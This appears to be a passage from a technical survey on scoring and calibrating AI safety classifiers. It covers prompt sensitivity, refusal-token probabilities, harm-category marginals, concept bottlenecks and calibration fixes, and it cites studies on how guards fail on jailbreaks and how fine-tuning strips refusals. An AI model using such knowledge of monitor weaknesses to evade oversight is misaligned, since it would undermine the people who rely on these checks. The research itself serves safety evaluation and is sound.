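Newer models remain sensitive to prompt wording. For each input, Weng and colleagues computed the standard deviation of the score across 15 prompts that asked for the same decision in different words. The average standard deviation ranged from 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the model and test set. The largest possible value is about 0.5, which occurs when the scores split about evenly between 0 and 1.

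Differences between prompts with the same output format accounted for 87% of the variance in scores, so little of it comes from whether a prompt permits only a label or a label followed by an explanation. Probability placed on tokens other than the labels doesn't fully explain the variance either, since the scores of Qwen3-VL-8B varied by 0.24 even though it put practically all its probability on "U" and "S".

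The wording of the prompt can even reverse the ranking of safe and unsafe images. Qwen3-VL-8B's AUROC on UnsafeBench was 0.80 with the best prompt but 0.43 with the worst, which means safe images tended to get higher risk scores than unsafe ones. The worst prompt looks unremarkable. It asks for a binary safety decision, defines the two labels and allows a short explanation in parentheses.

Large variation in an input's score across prompts is also a sign that the verdict may be wrong. On HoliSafe-Bench, the same model's verdicts were wrong 15% of the time for the tenth of inputs whose scores varied least, and 53% of the time for the tenth whose scores varied most. Averaging the scores from several prompts makes the result less dependent on any one of them. The average across all 15 prompts had a higher AUROC than a typical single prompt in most cases, but it requires running the model 15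 times for every input.

Rewording the policy has a similar effect. Weng and colleagues report that paraphrasing the policy in Hu's benchmark changed false-alarm rates by up to 48 percentage points. A model that tended to flag too much or too little kept that tendency in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test set.

Comparisons averaged over many texts are more robust than individual scores. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six chat models by how often a judge model found their responses harmful, using 12 wordings of the judge's prompt. The rankings had an average Kendall's tau of 0.89, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Most reversals were between models in the middle of the ranking.

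### When the score and the written answer disagree

In the earlier example, where "unsafe" has a probability of 0.06 and "safe" has 0.02, the model's most likely first token might be "This", and it might then write "This message is safe". That verdict would contradict the score of 0.75, which indicates "unsafe".

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured how often this happens with multiple-choice questions. They tested six chat models on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and on 414 survey questions about public issues. For each question, they noted which option letter had the highest probability as the first token. They then let the model write its full answer and used a separately trained classifier to identify the option it had chosen. They counted a mismatch when the two options differed.

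*Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by the same group, added Google's Gemma. The table shows the results on MMLU.

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy from written answer | Accuracy from first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0% | 51.2% |
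| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 50.8% | 30.2% |

On the survey questions, the mismatch for Llama 2 reached 66.2% in the 7-billion-parameter version and fell to 13.3% in the largest. Refusals were a major cause. Llama 2 7B also refused every MMLU question in the "moral scenarios" subject, although a program could still compare the probabilities of the option letters. This matters for safety classification because classifiers often have to judge the kind of text that chat models have learned to refuse.

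Many other mismatches come from the way models begin their answers. Gemma usually starts by repeating "Answer:", and Llama 2 starts with a space. Reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2 made the results slightly more robust to changes in the question, but using the written answer helped more.

Instructions help only partly. Telling the models to start with a single letter reduced the mismatch on survey questions for five of the six. Showing them an example that ended in "Answer: C" had the side effect of making "C" the most likely letter for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the instruction to start with a letter.

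When the software always picks the most likely token, a mismatch can occur only if the model begins with something other than a label or contradicts its label later. Hu avoids the first problem by supplying the fixed beginning of the answer and reading the probabilities for the next token, which should be one of the answer options. When Hu's models wrote full answers, a program could extract a verdict from all but 2 of the 8,388 answers.

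### Does this apply to fine-tuned guards?

Neither of the 2024 studies tested a guard model. Guards should have far fewer mismatches, because every example in their training data begins with a label, which teaches them to put nearly all the probability on the labels. Training can also make them less dependent on a particular format. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* found that models fine-tuned to classify performed equally well when the prompt was paraphrased or the labels changed from "0" and "1" to "yes" and "no". They were also more consistent across the two label formats than the original model. Scores for individual texts may still have changed, with some moving up and others down.

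Some changes to a guard's template should change its score. When Inan and colleagues trained Llama Guard, they removed the violated categories from the template in some examples and changed the correct answer to "safe". They also shuffled the category numbers so that the guard would use the list in the template instead of a memorised one. An operator who deletes a category should therefore see lower scores for texts that violate only that category. A change in score is a fault only if the template change leaves the meaning of the policy the same.

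Fine-tuned guards are still sensitive to the wording of the text they judge. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested guards, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, on paraphrases of responses that refused or agreed to a request. The scores varied even though the meaning stayed the same, and they varied more in smaller guards. Averaging over several templates might not help, because every template would contain the same paraphrase. The paper's solution is to train guards to be more consistent across paraphrases.

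## How can probabilities be assigned to named kinds of harm?

The renormalised score puts every unsafe text on one scale, so a request for help with fraud and a request for a bomb recipe can both score 0.9. Some guard models also output codes for categories of harm, and each code has its own probability. For models that don't output codes, researchers have added up the probabilities of related words, or trained classifiers that first score a text on concepts a person can understand.

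### Conditional, joint and marginal probability

Suppose a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.8. After "unsafe", the first code is S1 with a probability of 0.6 or S3 with 0.4. After S1, the guard adds S3 with a probability of 0.5 and otherwise stops. After S3, it always stops. Only four outputs are possible:

| Output | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| safe | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| unsafe, S1 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.24 |
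| unsafe, S1, S3 | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.24 |
| unsafe, S3 | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |

The conditional probability of S3 is its probability at the point where the guard writes it, given the output so far. In the output with both codes, this is 0.5. The joint probability is the probability of the whole output up to and including the code, here 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.24. The marginal probability is the total probability of all outputs that contain the code in any position:

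P(S3 | X) = sum of P(T | X) over every output T that contains S3

where X is the text being judged. S3 appears in the last two rows, so its marginal probability is 0.24 + 0.32 = 0.56.

An operator usually wants to know how likely the guard is to report a category, and only the marginal probability gives this. The conditional probability leaves out the probability of the verdict, so S3 would still have a probability of 0.5 after S1 even if "unsafe" had a probability of only 0.1. The joint probability is too low for S3 because S3 comes second, and its probability is therefore multiplied by that of S1.

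The choice of measure can change which category scores highest. S1 has a higher conditional probability (0.6) and joint probability (0.48) than S3, but its marginal probability, also 0.48, is lower than S3's 0.56. Software that always picks the most likely token would write S1 first, although the most likely complete output is S3 alone.

Marginal probabilities can add up to more than 1 (here 1.04) because one output can contain several codes. Dividing S3's marginal probability by the probability of "unsafe" gives 0.56 ÷ 0.8 = 0.7, the probability that the guard outputs S3 if it flags the text. This separates the kind of risk from the amount. For a guard such as YuFeng-XGuard, which outputs a single category as its first token, all three measures give the same number.

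### Searching the possible outputs

A real guard has far too many possible outputs to list. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, estimate the marginal probability with a search that follows only the likely ones:

1. Start with an empty output, which has a probability of 1, and run the guard to get the next-token distribution.
2. Keep the most likely tokens, up to a combined probability of, for example, 0.99.
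3. Add each of these tokens to the output in turn, and multiply the output's probability by the token's.
4. If the output now ends in a category code, add its probability to the total for that category.
5. Continue from each new output until it ends, reaches a length limit or becomes less likely than one in ten million.

The search also stops early on some paths when the guard is likely to end its output. Any discarded path may have contained a code, so the totals tend to be slightly too low.

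Praharaj and Kasundra found no public test set that matched Llama Guard's categories, so they generated one with language models whose refusal training had been undone. Each text was meant to violate at least two or three categories. Three language models then labelled the texts, and only those where at least two models agreed with the intended labels stayed in the set, leaving about 2,300. They also used BeaverTails, an existing safety benchmark, as a second test set. The table shows the results for Llama Guard 3.

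| Method | F1, synthetic | AUROC, synthetic | F1, BeaverTails | AUROC, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written codes only | 0.701 | – | 0.418 | – |
| Conditional | 0.701 | 0.777 | 0.418 | 0.640 |
| Joint | 0.700 | 0.777 | 0.419 | 0.640 |
| Marginal | 0.768 | 0.906 | 0.449 | 0.805 |

Conditional and joint scores exist only for codes that the guard generated. Applying a threshold to them can remove a code but can't add a missing one, which probably explains why the two scores hardly change F1. The marginal score also covers codes that the guard nearly generated.

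The method worked on a general model too. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was not specially trained as a guard model, reached a marginal AUROC of 0.934 on the synthetic texts and 0.809 on BeaverTails, slightly above Llama Guard 3 on both. Its F1 scores were lower, at 0.738 and 0.424.

The synthetic set is an easy test in some ways, because every text in it is harmful and the agreement rule removes many ambiguous cases. With no harmless texts, it can measure how well the guard names harms but not how well it separates harmful texts from harmless ones. The low F1 scores on BeaverTails may partly reflect its different categories. Praharaj and Kasundra do not explain how they set the thresholds for F1, so some of the F1 gain could come from tuning. AUROC avoids this problem because it does not depend on a single threshold. They also warn that exploring many outputs may be too slow for real-time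 moderation.

A marginal probability describes what the guard is likely to write, and neither AUROC nor F1 shows whether it is calibrated.

### Adding up the probabilities of related words

A protected model writes no category codes, but its next-token distribution still contains words associated with refusing or complying. A simple approach is to choose a group of such tokens, G, and add up their probabilities:

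mass of G = sum of p(token) over all tokens in G

If G contains words that begin refusals, the sum is called the refusal mass. G can be as small as one token. *SDialog* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for building and testing dialogue systems, measured probabilities for the first token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's replies. On harmful requests, "I" had an average probability of 0.95. On harmless ones, the probability was more spread out, and the most likely token, "Here", averaged 0.26.

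*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) checked this kind of shortcut against complete responses to questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama 3.1 8B began the large majority of its refusals with "I", but almost none of its answers, which most often began with "The" or "To". For Qwen3-8B, the shortcut had to include both "I" and "As", because the model also begins refusals with "As a language model".

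This check measures how often refusals begin with "I". An operator who sees a high probability for "I" needs to know how often responses that begin with "I" are refusals, which depends on how common refusals are. Suppose 95% of refusals and 5% of answers begin with "I". If the model refuses half of all requests, 95% of the responses that begin with "I" are refusals. If it refuses only 1%, the figure drops to 0.0095 ÷ (0.0095 + 0.0495), or about 16%.

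Longer openings are less ambiguous than single words. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 refusal openings by hand, computed the probability of each complete opening and added the probabilities. Such a sum is a true probability only if no opening on the list is the beginning of another. They calculated this sum for five models that can write code, before and after fine-tuning on harmful examples. Fine-tuning reduced the average sum from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07.

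Even a high refusal probability didn't guarantee a refusal. In another test, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on a different set of harmful examples and gave it 110 harmful requests. The initial refusal probability was at least 0.9 for 32 of them, but the model still went on to produce harmful content for 22 of those 32. Fine-tuning had damaged this model's refusals, so the rate should be much lower in an intact model.

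### Choosing the words from data

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Positions*, used a partly automatic method to select refusal tokens for diffusion language models, which predict all positions of a response at once and fix some of them at each step, instead of writing from left to right. They measured how much safety training changed each token's probability, averaged over harmful prompts, early steps and the first eight positions. They took the tokens whose probability rose most, then removed those that were also common in responses to harmless programming problems.

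The top ten tokens for LLaDA, one of the two models, were "sorry", "cannot", "unable", "'t", "but", "assist", "information", "illegal", "dangerous" and "provide". The comparison group consisted of compliance tokens such as "Sure", "Here" and "Step", taken from frequent words in unsafe responses and filtered by hand.

Safe responses had a much higher refusal mass than unsafe ones during the early and middle steps. But in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a refusal token was the most likely candidate at some early position for at least one step. The model fixed such a token in only 4.1% of these responses, compared with 98% of the safe ones. The refusal signal also lasted about 21 consecutive steps in safe responses, compared with 7 in unsafe ones. Reading a single step could therefore miss the difference.

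In *Safety Instincts*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) sorted words by hand into three groups: "risk articulation" ("Sorry", "I cannot", "illegal"), "compliance signals" ("Sure", "Here", "steps") and general words. They measured the entropy of the next-token distribution at each word the model wrote, rather than adding up probabilities. Entropy is −Σ p log p over the vocabulary, and is low when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. It was lowest for risk articulation and highest for compliance signals, so the models' next-token predictions were more certain in refusals.

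### Synonyms and ambiguous words

The two groupings conflict on "assist" and "provide", which Wang and colleagues treat as refusal tokens and Shen and colleagues treat as compliance signals. Both choices make sense, since a model can write "I can't assist with that" or "I'm happy to assist". The filter that Wang and colleagues used could easily miss this ambiguity, because responses to programming problems seldom include offers to "assist".

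A group sum treats every token in the group as a certain refusal and every other token as a certain non-refusal. The exact formula would weight each token:

P(refusal) = sum of p(token) × P(refusal | token) over the whole vocabulary

Suppose the first token is "I" with a probability of 0.5, "Sorry" with 0.2 and "Sure" with 0.3. If 60% of the continuations after "I" are refusals, as are all of those after "Sorry" and none after "Sure", the probability of a refusal is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.5. Adding the probabilities of "I" and "Sorry" would overestimate it at 0.7, and using "Sorry" alone would underestimate it at 0.2.

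Leaving out synonyms or alternative spellings makes a group's score too low, as it does with verdict labels. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) looked for the direction in Qwen3-1.7B's internal state that best separates declining to answer from giving a wrong answer. The model declined because it lacked knowledge, not for safety reasons. The ten tokens that this direction promotes most strongly were all versions of "as", which opens phrases such as "As an AI". A group that included only one version would leave out the probability of the other nine.

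Longer lists reduce this loss but include more ambiguous words. They also make groups hard to compare. If an operator lists 60 words for weapons and 10 for fraud, the weapons group may have more probability just because it covers more of the vocabulary. Weighting words by the similarity of their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens in a model) would avoid a sharp boundary between groups.

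A group of words that works for one model may fail for another. *First Token Matters* (2026) found that reasoning models tend to begin with "Okay" or "Alright" even when they later refuse, so these words do not indicate compliance in those models.

None of these papers used token groups to tell kinds of harm apart. Refusals of a weapons request and a fraud request can both begin with "I", so the first token gives little readable evidence of which request the model received. Words about the topic usually appear later in the response, if at all.

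### Readable concepts before the final score

In a standard concept bottleneck model, one model scores the input for each concept on a list, and a second model computes the final label from these scores alone (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022, *Learn to explain yourself, when you can*). In a safety classifier, the concepts might be "mentions a weapon", "asks for instructions" and "is clearly fiction". Each score could be a guard's renormalised probability of answering "yes" to a question about that concept.

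The second model is easiest to read if it is a weighted sum. Suppose its log-odds for "unsafe" are

2 × weapon + 3 × instructions − 1 × fiction − 3

and a text scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on the three concepts. The sum is 1.8 + 2.4 − 0.1 − 3 = 1.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. An auditor can see that the request for instructions contributed most. They can also set that concept to 0, which lowers the log-odds to −1.3 and the probability to 0.21.

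Choosing the concepts is difficult. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses adjectives to recognise hate speech and replies that counter it, because a language model can judge how well an adjective fits a text and a person can check the judgment. In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) instead let the classifier learn its own concepts during training. They then name these concepts with the help of a language model, which is given typical phrases and examples. They warn that automatically generated names can sound plausible even when the evidence for them is weak.

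### What does a concept bottleneck cost in accuracy?

*Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) compared bottleneck classifiers with ordinary fine-tuned ones on four text datasets. With GPT-2 as the underlying model, the basic bottleneck was 0.8 to 5.0 percentage points less accurate. Correcting the concept scores reduced the gap to at most 1.9 points and made the bottleneck slightly more accurate on one dataset. With the newer Gemma 2 2B and the same correction, the bottleneck was at most 0.7 points less accurate, and it was more accurate on two datasets. An older approach, in which a language model labels the concepts directly, was 1.3 to 16.4 points less accurate than the fine-tuned classifiers.

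Ranjbar and colleagues report that their bottleneck performs similarly to an unrestricted classifier on toxicity detection. It does worse on a task with many fine-grained emotion categories, especially on rare ones. This could matter for safety categories, some of which are also rare.

### How information leaks through concept scores

High accuracy can be misleading, because the scores may contain information unrelated to the concepts' names. Lockhart and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only scores for the concepts "is a three" and "is a four". It did substantially better than chance even when the training images contained no threes or fours. If the scores had reflected only the named concepts, both should have been "no" for every image, and the model could not have used them to tell odd digits from even ones.

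The second model could succeed because the scores were graded rather than just "yes" or "no". An eight might score 0.03 on "is a three" and a one only 0.001, and the second model can learn to use such differences. This is called leakage, and it could also happen in a safety classifier. If drug recipes tend to score 0.04 on "mentions a weapon" and cake recipes 0.01, the second model could use the weapon score to detect drugs, but an auditor would read that score as weak evidence of a weapon. Small differences between low probabilities can contain a lot of information, as with the rare tokens that help to reconstruct prompts.

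Lockhart and colleagues prevent leakage by rounding each score to 0 or 1 and training the two stages separately. With two concepts, the second model can receive only four different inputs, which leaves much less room for hidden information. But rounding removes real differences in confidence, since scores of 0.51 and 0.99 both become 1.

Developers can look for leakage by changing a concept score by hand. If correcting a wrong concept does not improve the final label, the second model was probably using the score for something else. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports this pattern on one image dataset, where standard bottlenecks were highly accurate but correcting their concepts had little effect. A bottleneck may therefore match an unrestricted classifier because its concepts are good, or because much of the information bypasses them.

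### SafetyAnalyst: features written in words

*SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) also uses a simple final formula, but a language model generates the features in words. Given a prompt, the model lists everyone who might be affected if an AI system complied. For each of them, it lists actions that could harm or benefit them and the effects of each action. It labels every effect by likelihood (low, medium or high), extent (from minor to major) and whether it is immediate.

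A separate formula turns the list into a harmfulness score. Each effect contributes the product of the weights for its type of action, likelihood, extent and immediacy, and benefits lower the score. The formula has 28 weights, 16 of them for categories of harmful action such as self-harm and deception. Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts.

The fitted weights are easy to inspect. Defamation has the highest weight of any harmful action, followed by child harm. Unlikely effects have almost no weight. A benefit counts for 7.6% as much as an otherwise equal harm, so about 13 benefits cancel one harm. An operator who disagrees with the weights can change them without retraining the language models.

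SafetyAnalyst averaged an F1 of 0.81 on public benchmarks of harmful prompts, while the other moderation systems in the comparison scored below 0.72. So readable features do not have to make a classifier less accurate. However, the comparison does not isolate their effect, because SafetyAnalyst also learned from 18.5 million features generated by much larger models and writes a long analysis before scoring.

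The formula shows exactly how the listed effects produce the score, but not why the language model listed them. An alarming word in the prompt might lead the model to list more victims and more severe effects, which would raise the score. Prompts in the training data had on average more than ten affected parties, with at least three actions for each party and three effects for each action. A person can read any one of these 90 or more effects but would struggle to check them all.

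### What if the real grounds are not on the list?

A fixed list of harm categories omits most of the things that might influence a classifier. The early version of HaloGuard 2.0 largely ignored the response. If it had output category codes, they would still have indicated a kind of harm, because no harm taxonomy has a code for ignoring the response. This problem affects each method to a different degree.

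If a guard must write at least one category code after "unsafe", the marginal probabilities of its categories must add up to at least the probability of "unsafe". Low marginal probabilities for all the categories would suggest that none fits well. But the guard may also put nearly all the probability on one unsuitable code, particularly if the list has a catch-all such as "criminal planning" in the original Llama Guard.

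Grouping tokens does not require all of the probability to be assigned to a named group, as long as the operator also reports what is left over. If the refusal group has a probability of 0.3 and the compliance group 0.1, the report shows that the other 0.6 is unexplained. Renormalising over the two groups would change their probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25 and hide the unexplained 0.6.

Lockhart and colleagues object that standard concept bottlenecks give a rationale for every prediction. In their alternative, the first model also predicts the final label directly. If no concept scores above 0.75, the system uses this direct prediction and gives no explanation. This helps when the model is unsure about all the concepts, but if the real reason for a text's label is missing from the list, the text may still score 0.9 on a listed concept.

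In a strict bottleneck with rounded scores, the second model can use only the listed concepts, so omitting an important one should lower accuracy, which developers can measure. Leakage removes this warning because another concept's score can carry the missing information. Even without leakage, the first model may have computed a concept's score from an irrelevant feature of the input.

A longer list would not solve this. Suppose a guard gives the weapons code to every text that contains the word "bomb". The right category is already on its list, and it labels a bomb recipe correctly, but it would give the same code to a review that calls a film a bomb. A reader who saw only the recipe and its code could not tell that the guard had relied on a single word.

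## Are the probabilities accurate?

A renormalised score of 0.95 is accurate as the probability that a text is unsafe only if about 95 of every 100 texts that receive it are labelled "unsafe" in a test set. Most guard models that researchers have tested don't meet this standard, usually because their scores are too extreme.

### Calibration, ECE and the Brier score

A guard's confidence is the probability it assigns to its verdict, so a score of 0.05 for "unsafe" means a "safe" verdict with 95% confidence. The guard is calibrated if the share of correct verdicts at each confidence level equals that confidence. If it gives 100 "unsafe" verdicts at 95% confidence and 80 are correct, its confidence is 15 percentage points too high.

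The expected calibration error (ECE) averages such gaps. Researchers sort the verdicts into groups with similar confidence and compute

ECE = sum over groups of (share of all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If the same guard also gives 100 verdicts at 60% confidence and 55 of them are correct, its ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10, or 10%.

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all texts, without sorting them into groups. Here p is the probability of "unsafe", and y is 1 for unsafe texts and 0 for safe ones. For the 100 verdicts at 95%, 80 of them correct, the score is (80 × 0.05² + 20 × 0.95²) ÷ 100 = 0.1825. If the guard had given those same verdicts 80% confidence, the score would be 0.16. A guard that gave every text a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25.

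Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, use a standard decomposition of the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the score and the actual frequency, here 0.15² = 0.0225. Resolution measures how much the share of unsafe texts varies from one score to another, and it is zero here because all 100 texts have the same score. Uncertainty is the variance of the labels, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, which no guard can change. A low Brier score can therefore come from good calibration, good separation of safe from unsafe texts, or both.

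Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability given to the correct label. It penalises confident errors most heavily. A score of 0.5 for every text gives an NLL of 0.69.

### Which decisions need calibration, and which need ranking?

A guard that scores every unsafe text 0.4 and every safe one 0.1 ranks them perfectly, but it is badly calibrated and misses every unsafe text at a threshold of 0.5. If 30% of the texts are unsafe, a guard that scores every text 0.3 is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish safe texts from unsafe ones.

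Hu found a less extreme version of this contrast in six general-purpose models. For all six, the confidence they stated on a scale from 1 to 10 was better calibrated than their token probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence had an ECE of 8.6%, compared with 19.5% for its token probabilities. But for all six models, the token probabilities were better at ranking correct verdicts above wrong ones.

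Ranking matters most to an operator who has a fixed number of human reviews and wants to use them on the most doubtful texts. When Hu set aside the half of the texts with the lowest confidence, Gemma 2 9B's error rate on the remaining half was 8.4%, compared with 17.3% on the full set. OLMo-2-7B's error rate on its remaining half was 24.7%, although it had the lowest ECE of the five models in the main ranking.

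Calibration matters when the probability itself is used in a calculation. If missing an unsafe text is nine times as bad as blocking a safe one, the operator should block every text with a probability above 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. If the probabilities are miscalibrated, the best threshold may be far from 0.1. An operator with enough labelled examples can instead try many thresholds on them and keep the one whose errors do the least harm overall, which requires only that the scores rank the texts well.

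### Nine guard models in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nine guards on twelve datasets and found an average ECE above 10% for every guard, a level they consider poor. For prompts, the averages ranged from 14.4% (WildGuard) to 28.5% (the original Llama Guard). For responses, they ranged from 11.4% (MD-Judge) to 28.0% (a HarmBench classifier based on Llama 2).

Most of the guards were overconfident. On one set of prompts, most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. The two Aegis guards and MD-Judge were exceptions. Modern neural networks usually err toward overconfidence, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026).

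Calibration was worse for jailbreak prompts. The six guards that can judge prompts had ECEs between 34.9% and 69.3% on these prompts, but between 12.1% and 30.8% on the responses to them. Longer jailbreaks did not produce larger errors, so length alone doesn't explain the poor calibration.

WildGuard had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9% and an F1 of 92.8%. If both figures are right, overconfidence can't be the main cause of the error. That F1 means WildGuard misjudged at most 13.4% of the texts, so wrong verdicts can add at most 13.4 percentage points to the ECE. The rest must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence.

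The ECE also varied with the model that wrote the response. WildGuard's was 9.2% on responses from Qwen but 37.3% on those from Koala, an early open chat model. Liu and colleagues suspect that guards trained on a single model's responses generalise poorly, but WildGuard's training data came from several models. Some of the variation is probably chance, because the ECE for each model was calculated from only 33 to 69 responses.

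### A comparison from 2026

Lek and colleagues compared newer guards with their own, LLaDA-Guard. The table shows averages for some of them. The AUPRC average covers six benchmarks, and the other columns add a seventh that contains only harmless prompts with alarming words.

| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
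| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 90.6% | 11.8% | 0.108 | 0.35 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.119 | 0.40 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 90.6% | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has the highest ECE in the table. Its ECE was 3.2% on one set of responses, but 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation prompts and 23.5% on the harmless prompts. Part of the error may come from the test's strict setting, which counts "controversial" as unsafe.

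Llama Guard 4's NLL is more than twice the 0.69 that a constant score of 0.5 would give, but its Brier score is unremarkable. A few errors made with extreme confidence would produce this pattern, because a single text's Brier score can't exceed 1, while its NLL has no upper limit.

LLaDA-Guard has the best average on all three calibration measures, but it isn't the best on every benchmark. On BeaverTails, its ECE was 14.2%, compared with 10.5% for the smallest Qwen3Guard.

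These figures can't be compared with those from 2024, even for the same guard and benchmark. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts with similar wording, Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 13.9% for Llama Guard 3, and Lek and colleagues measured 7.7%. Different templates or ways of grouping verdicts might explain the gap.

### How LLaDA-Guard computes its score

Most guards read the text and predict the label. LLaDA-Guard does the reverse and measures how well each label predicts the text. It is a diffusion language model, which can fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. To judge a prompt, it works as follows:

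1. Place the label "unsafe" next to the prompt and hide about 15% of the prompt's tokens.
2. Compute the log-probability that the model gives to each hidden token, add these up, and scale the sum to the length of the whole prompt.
3. Repeat this with other hidden tokens, three times in all, and average the results.
4. Do the same with the label "safe".
5. Subtract the "safe" result from the "unsafe" result to get the score s.

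If the prompt's estimated log-probability is −40 given the label "unsafe" and −42 given "safe", the difference s is 2. If safe and unsafe texts are equally common, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s)) = 0.88 for "unsafe". For a response, the model hides only the response's tokens, and the prompt stays visible.

This method counts every token of the judged text towards the score, which should make it harder for the guard to rely on one alarming phrase or on the prompt alone. Lek and colleagues tested reliance on the prompt by attaching the same safe response to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one, for 250 pairs. The unsafe prompt raised the share of "unsafe" verdicts by 6 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard and by 42 for Qwen3Guard. The share hardly changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate templates for prompts and responses.

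It is less clear whether the method causes the better calibration. Reading an ordinary verdict token from the same model lowered the average AUPRC on five benchmarks from 91.6% to 88.9%, but Lek and colleagues did not report the calibration of that version. The comparison also puts the verdict token at a disadvantage, because training rewarded the model for reconstructing text. Reconstruction is also slower, because it requires three estimates for each of two labels, while a normal guard runs once.

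### Temperature scaling

Operators can also correct the scores of an existing guard. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds d by a number T, the temperature:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d ÷ T))

1. Collect labelled examples and record the guard's log-odds for each.
2. Find the T that gives the lowest NLL on these examples.
3. Divide the log-odds of every new text by this T.

Temperature scaling with a T above 1 moves all scores towards 0.5. In the worked case, a confidence of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.94, and the observed accuracy of 80% to 1.39, so a T of 2.94 ÷ 1.39 = 2.1 corrects the overconfidence. The ranking and the verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. Temperature scaling therefore can't fix a guard that flags the wrong texts, or separate scores that were rounded to exactly 1. Such rounding is a problem for guards that reason before their verdict.

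Hu fitted one temperature for each of the six general-purpose models on half of the test items. On the other half, the ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo-2-7B to 9.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. A temperature of 9 reduces a confidence of 99% to 62%, which is reasonable for Llama-3.1-8B because it was right only 54% of the time.

Liu and colleagues got much smaller gains because they fitted the temperature on one dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. This temperature lowered the average ECE on responses for eight of the nine guards, typically by 1 to 3 points, but raised it for MD-Judge from 11.4% to 14.5%. Fitting the temperature on examples from the same source as the test data helped more. On the WildGuard test prompts, the original Llama Guard had an ECE of 28.6%. The XSTest temperature reduced this to 26.0%, and one fitted on 100 examples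 from WildGuard's training data reduced it to 19.9%.

### Contextual calibration

Contextual calibration corrects a guard's general preference for one label without requiring labelled examples. Like the correction by Holtzman and colleagues, it divides each label's probability by the probability that label gets when the template contains no real text, such as when it's filled with a single space. It then rescales the two results to add up to 1.

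Contextual calibration divides each label's probability by the probability the model gives that label for an input with no content, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Llama Guard 3 gave a single space a 90.5% probability of being safe. If it scores a text 0.30 for "unsafe" and 0.70 for "safe", the division gives 0.30 ÷ 0.095 = 3.16 and 0.70 ÷ 0.905 = 0.77, so the corrected "unsafe" score is 3.16 ÷ 3.93 = 0.80. The method adds the same constant to every text's log-odds, while temperature scaling divides them by a constant. Contextual calibration can therefore change verdicts, as it does here, but not the ranking of texts.

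Liu and colleagues tested a correction that estimates a guard's bias from an empty template. On prompts, it lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) for five of the six guards but raised WildGuard's from 14.4% to 24.1%. On responses, it worsened calibration for seven of the nine guards. They suggest that the empty template gives a poor estimate of a guard's bias when the real input is a long exchange.

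The gains on prompts partly depend on the choice of datasets. Two of the seven contain only unsafe prompts, and a shift towards "unsafe" almost always helps there. Without those two, contextual calibration raises the average ECE from 19.2% to 19.9% for Llama Guard 3 and from 20.7% to 22.0% for Llama Guard 2. It still lowers the average ECE for the original Llama Guard, from 19.7% to 17.8%.

### What do statistical guarantees certify?

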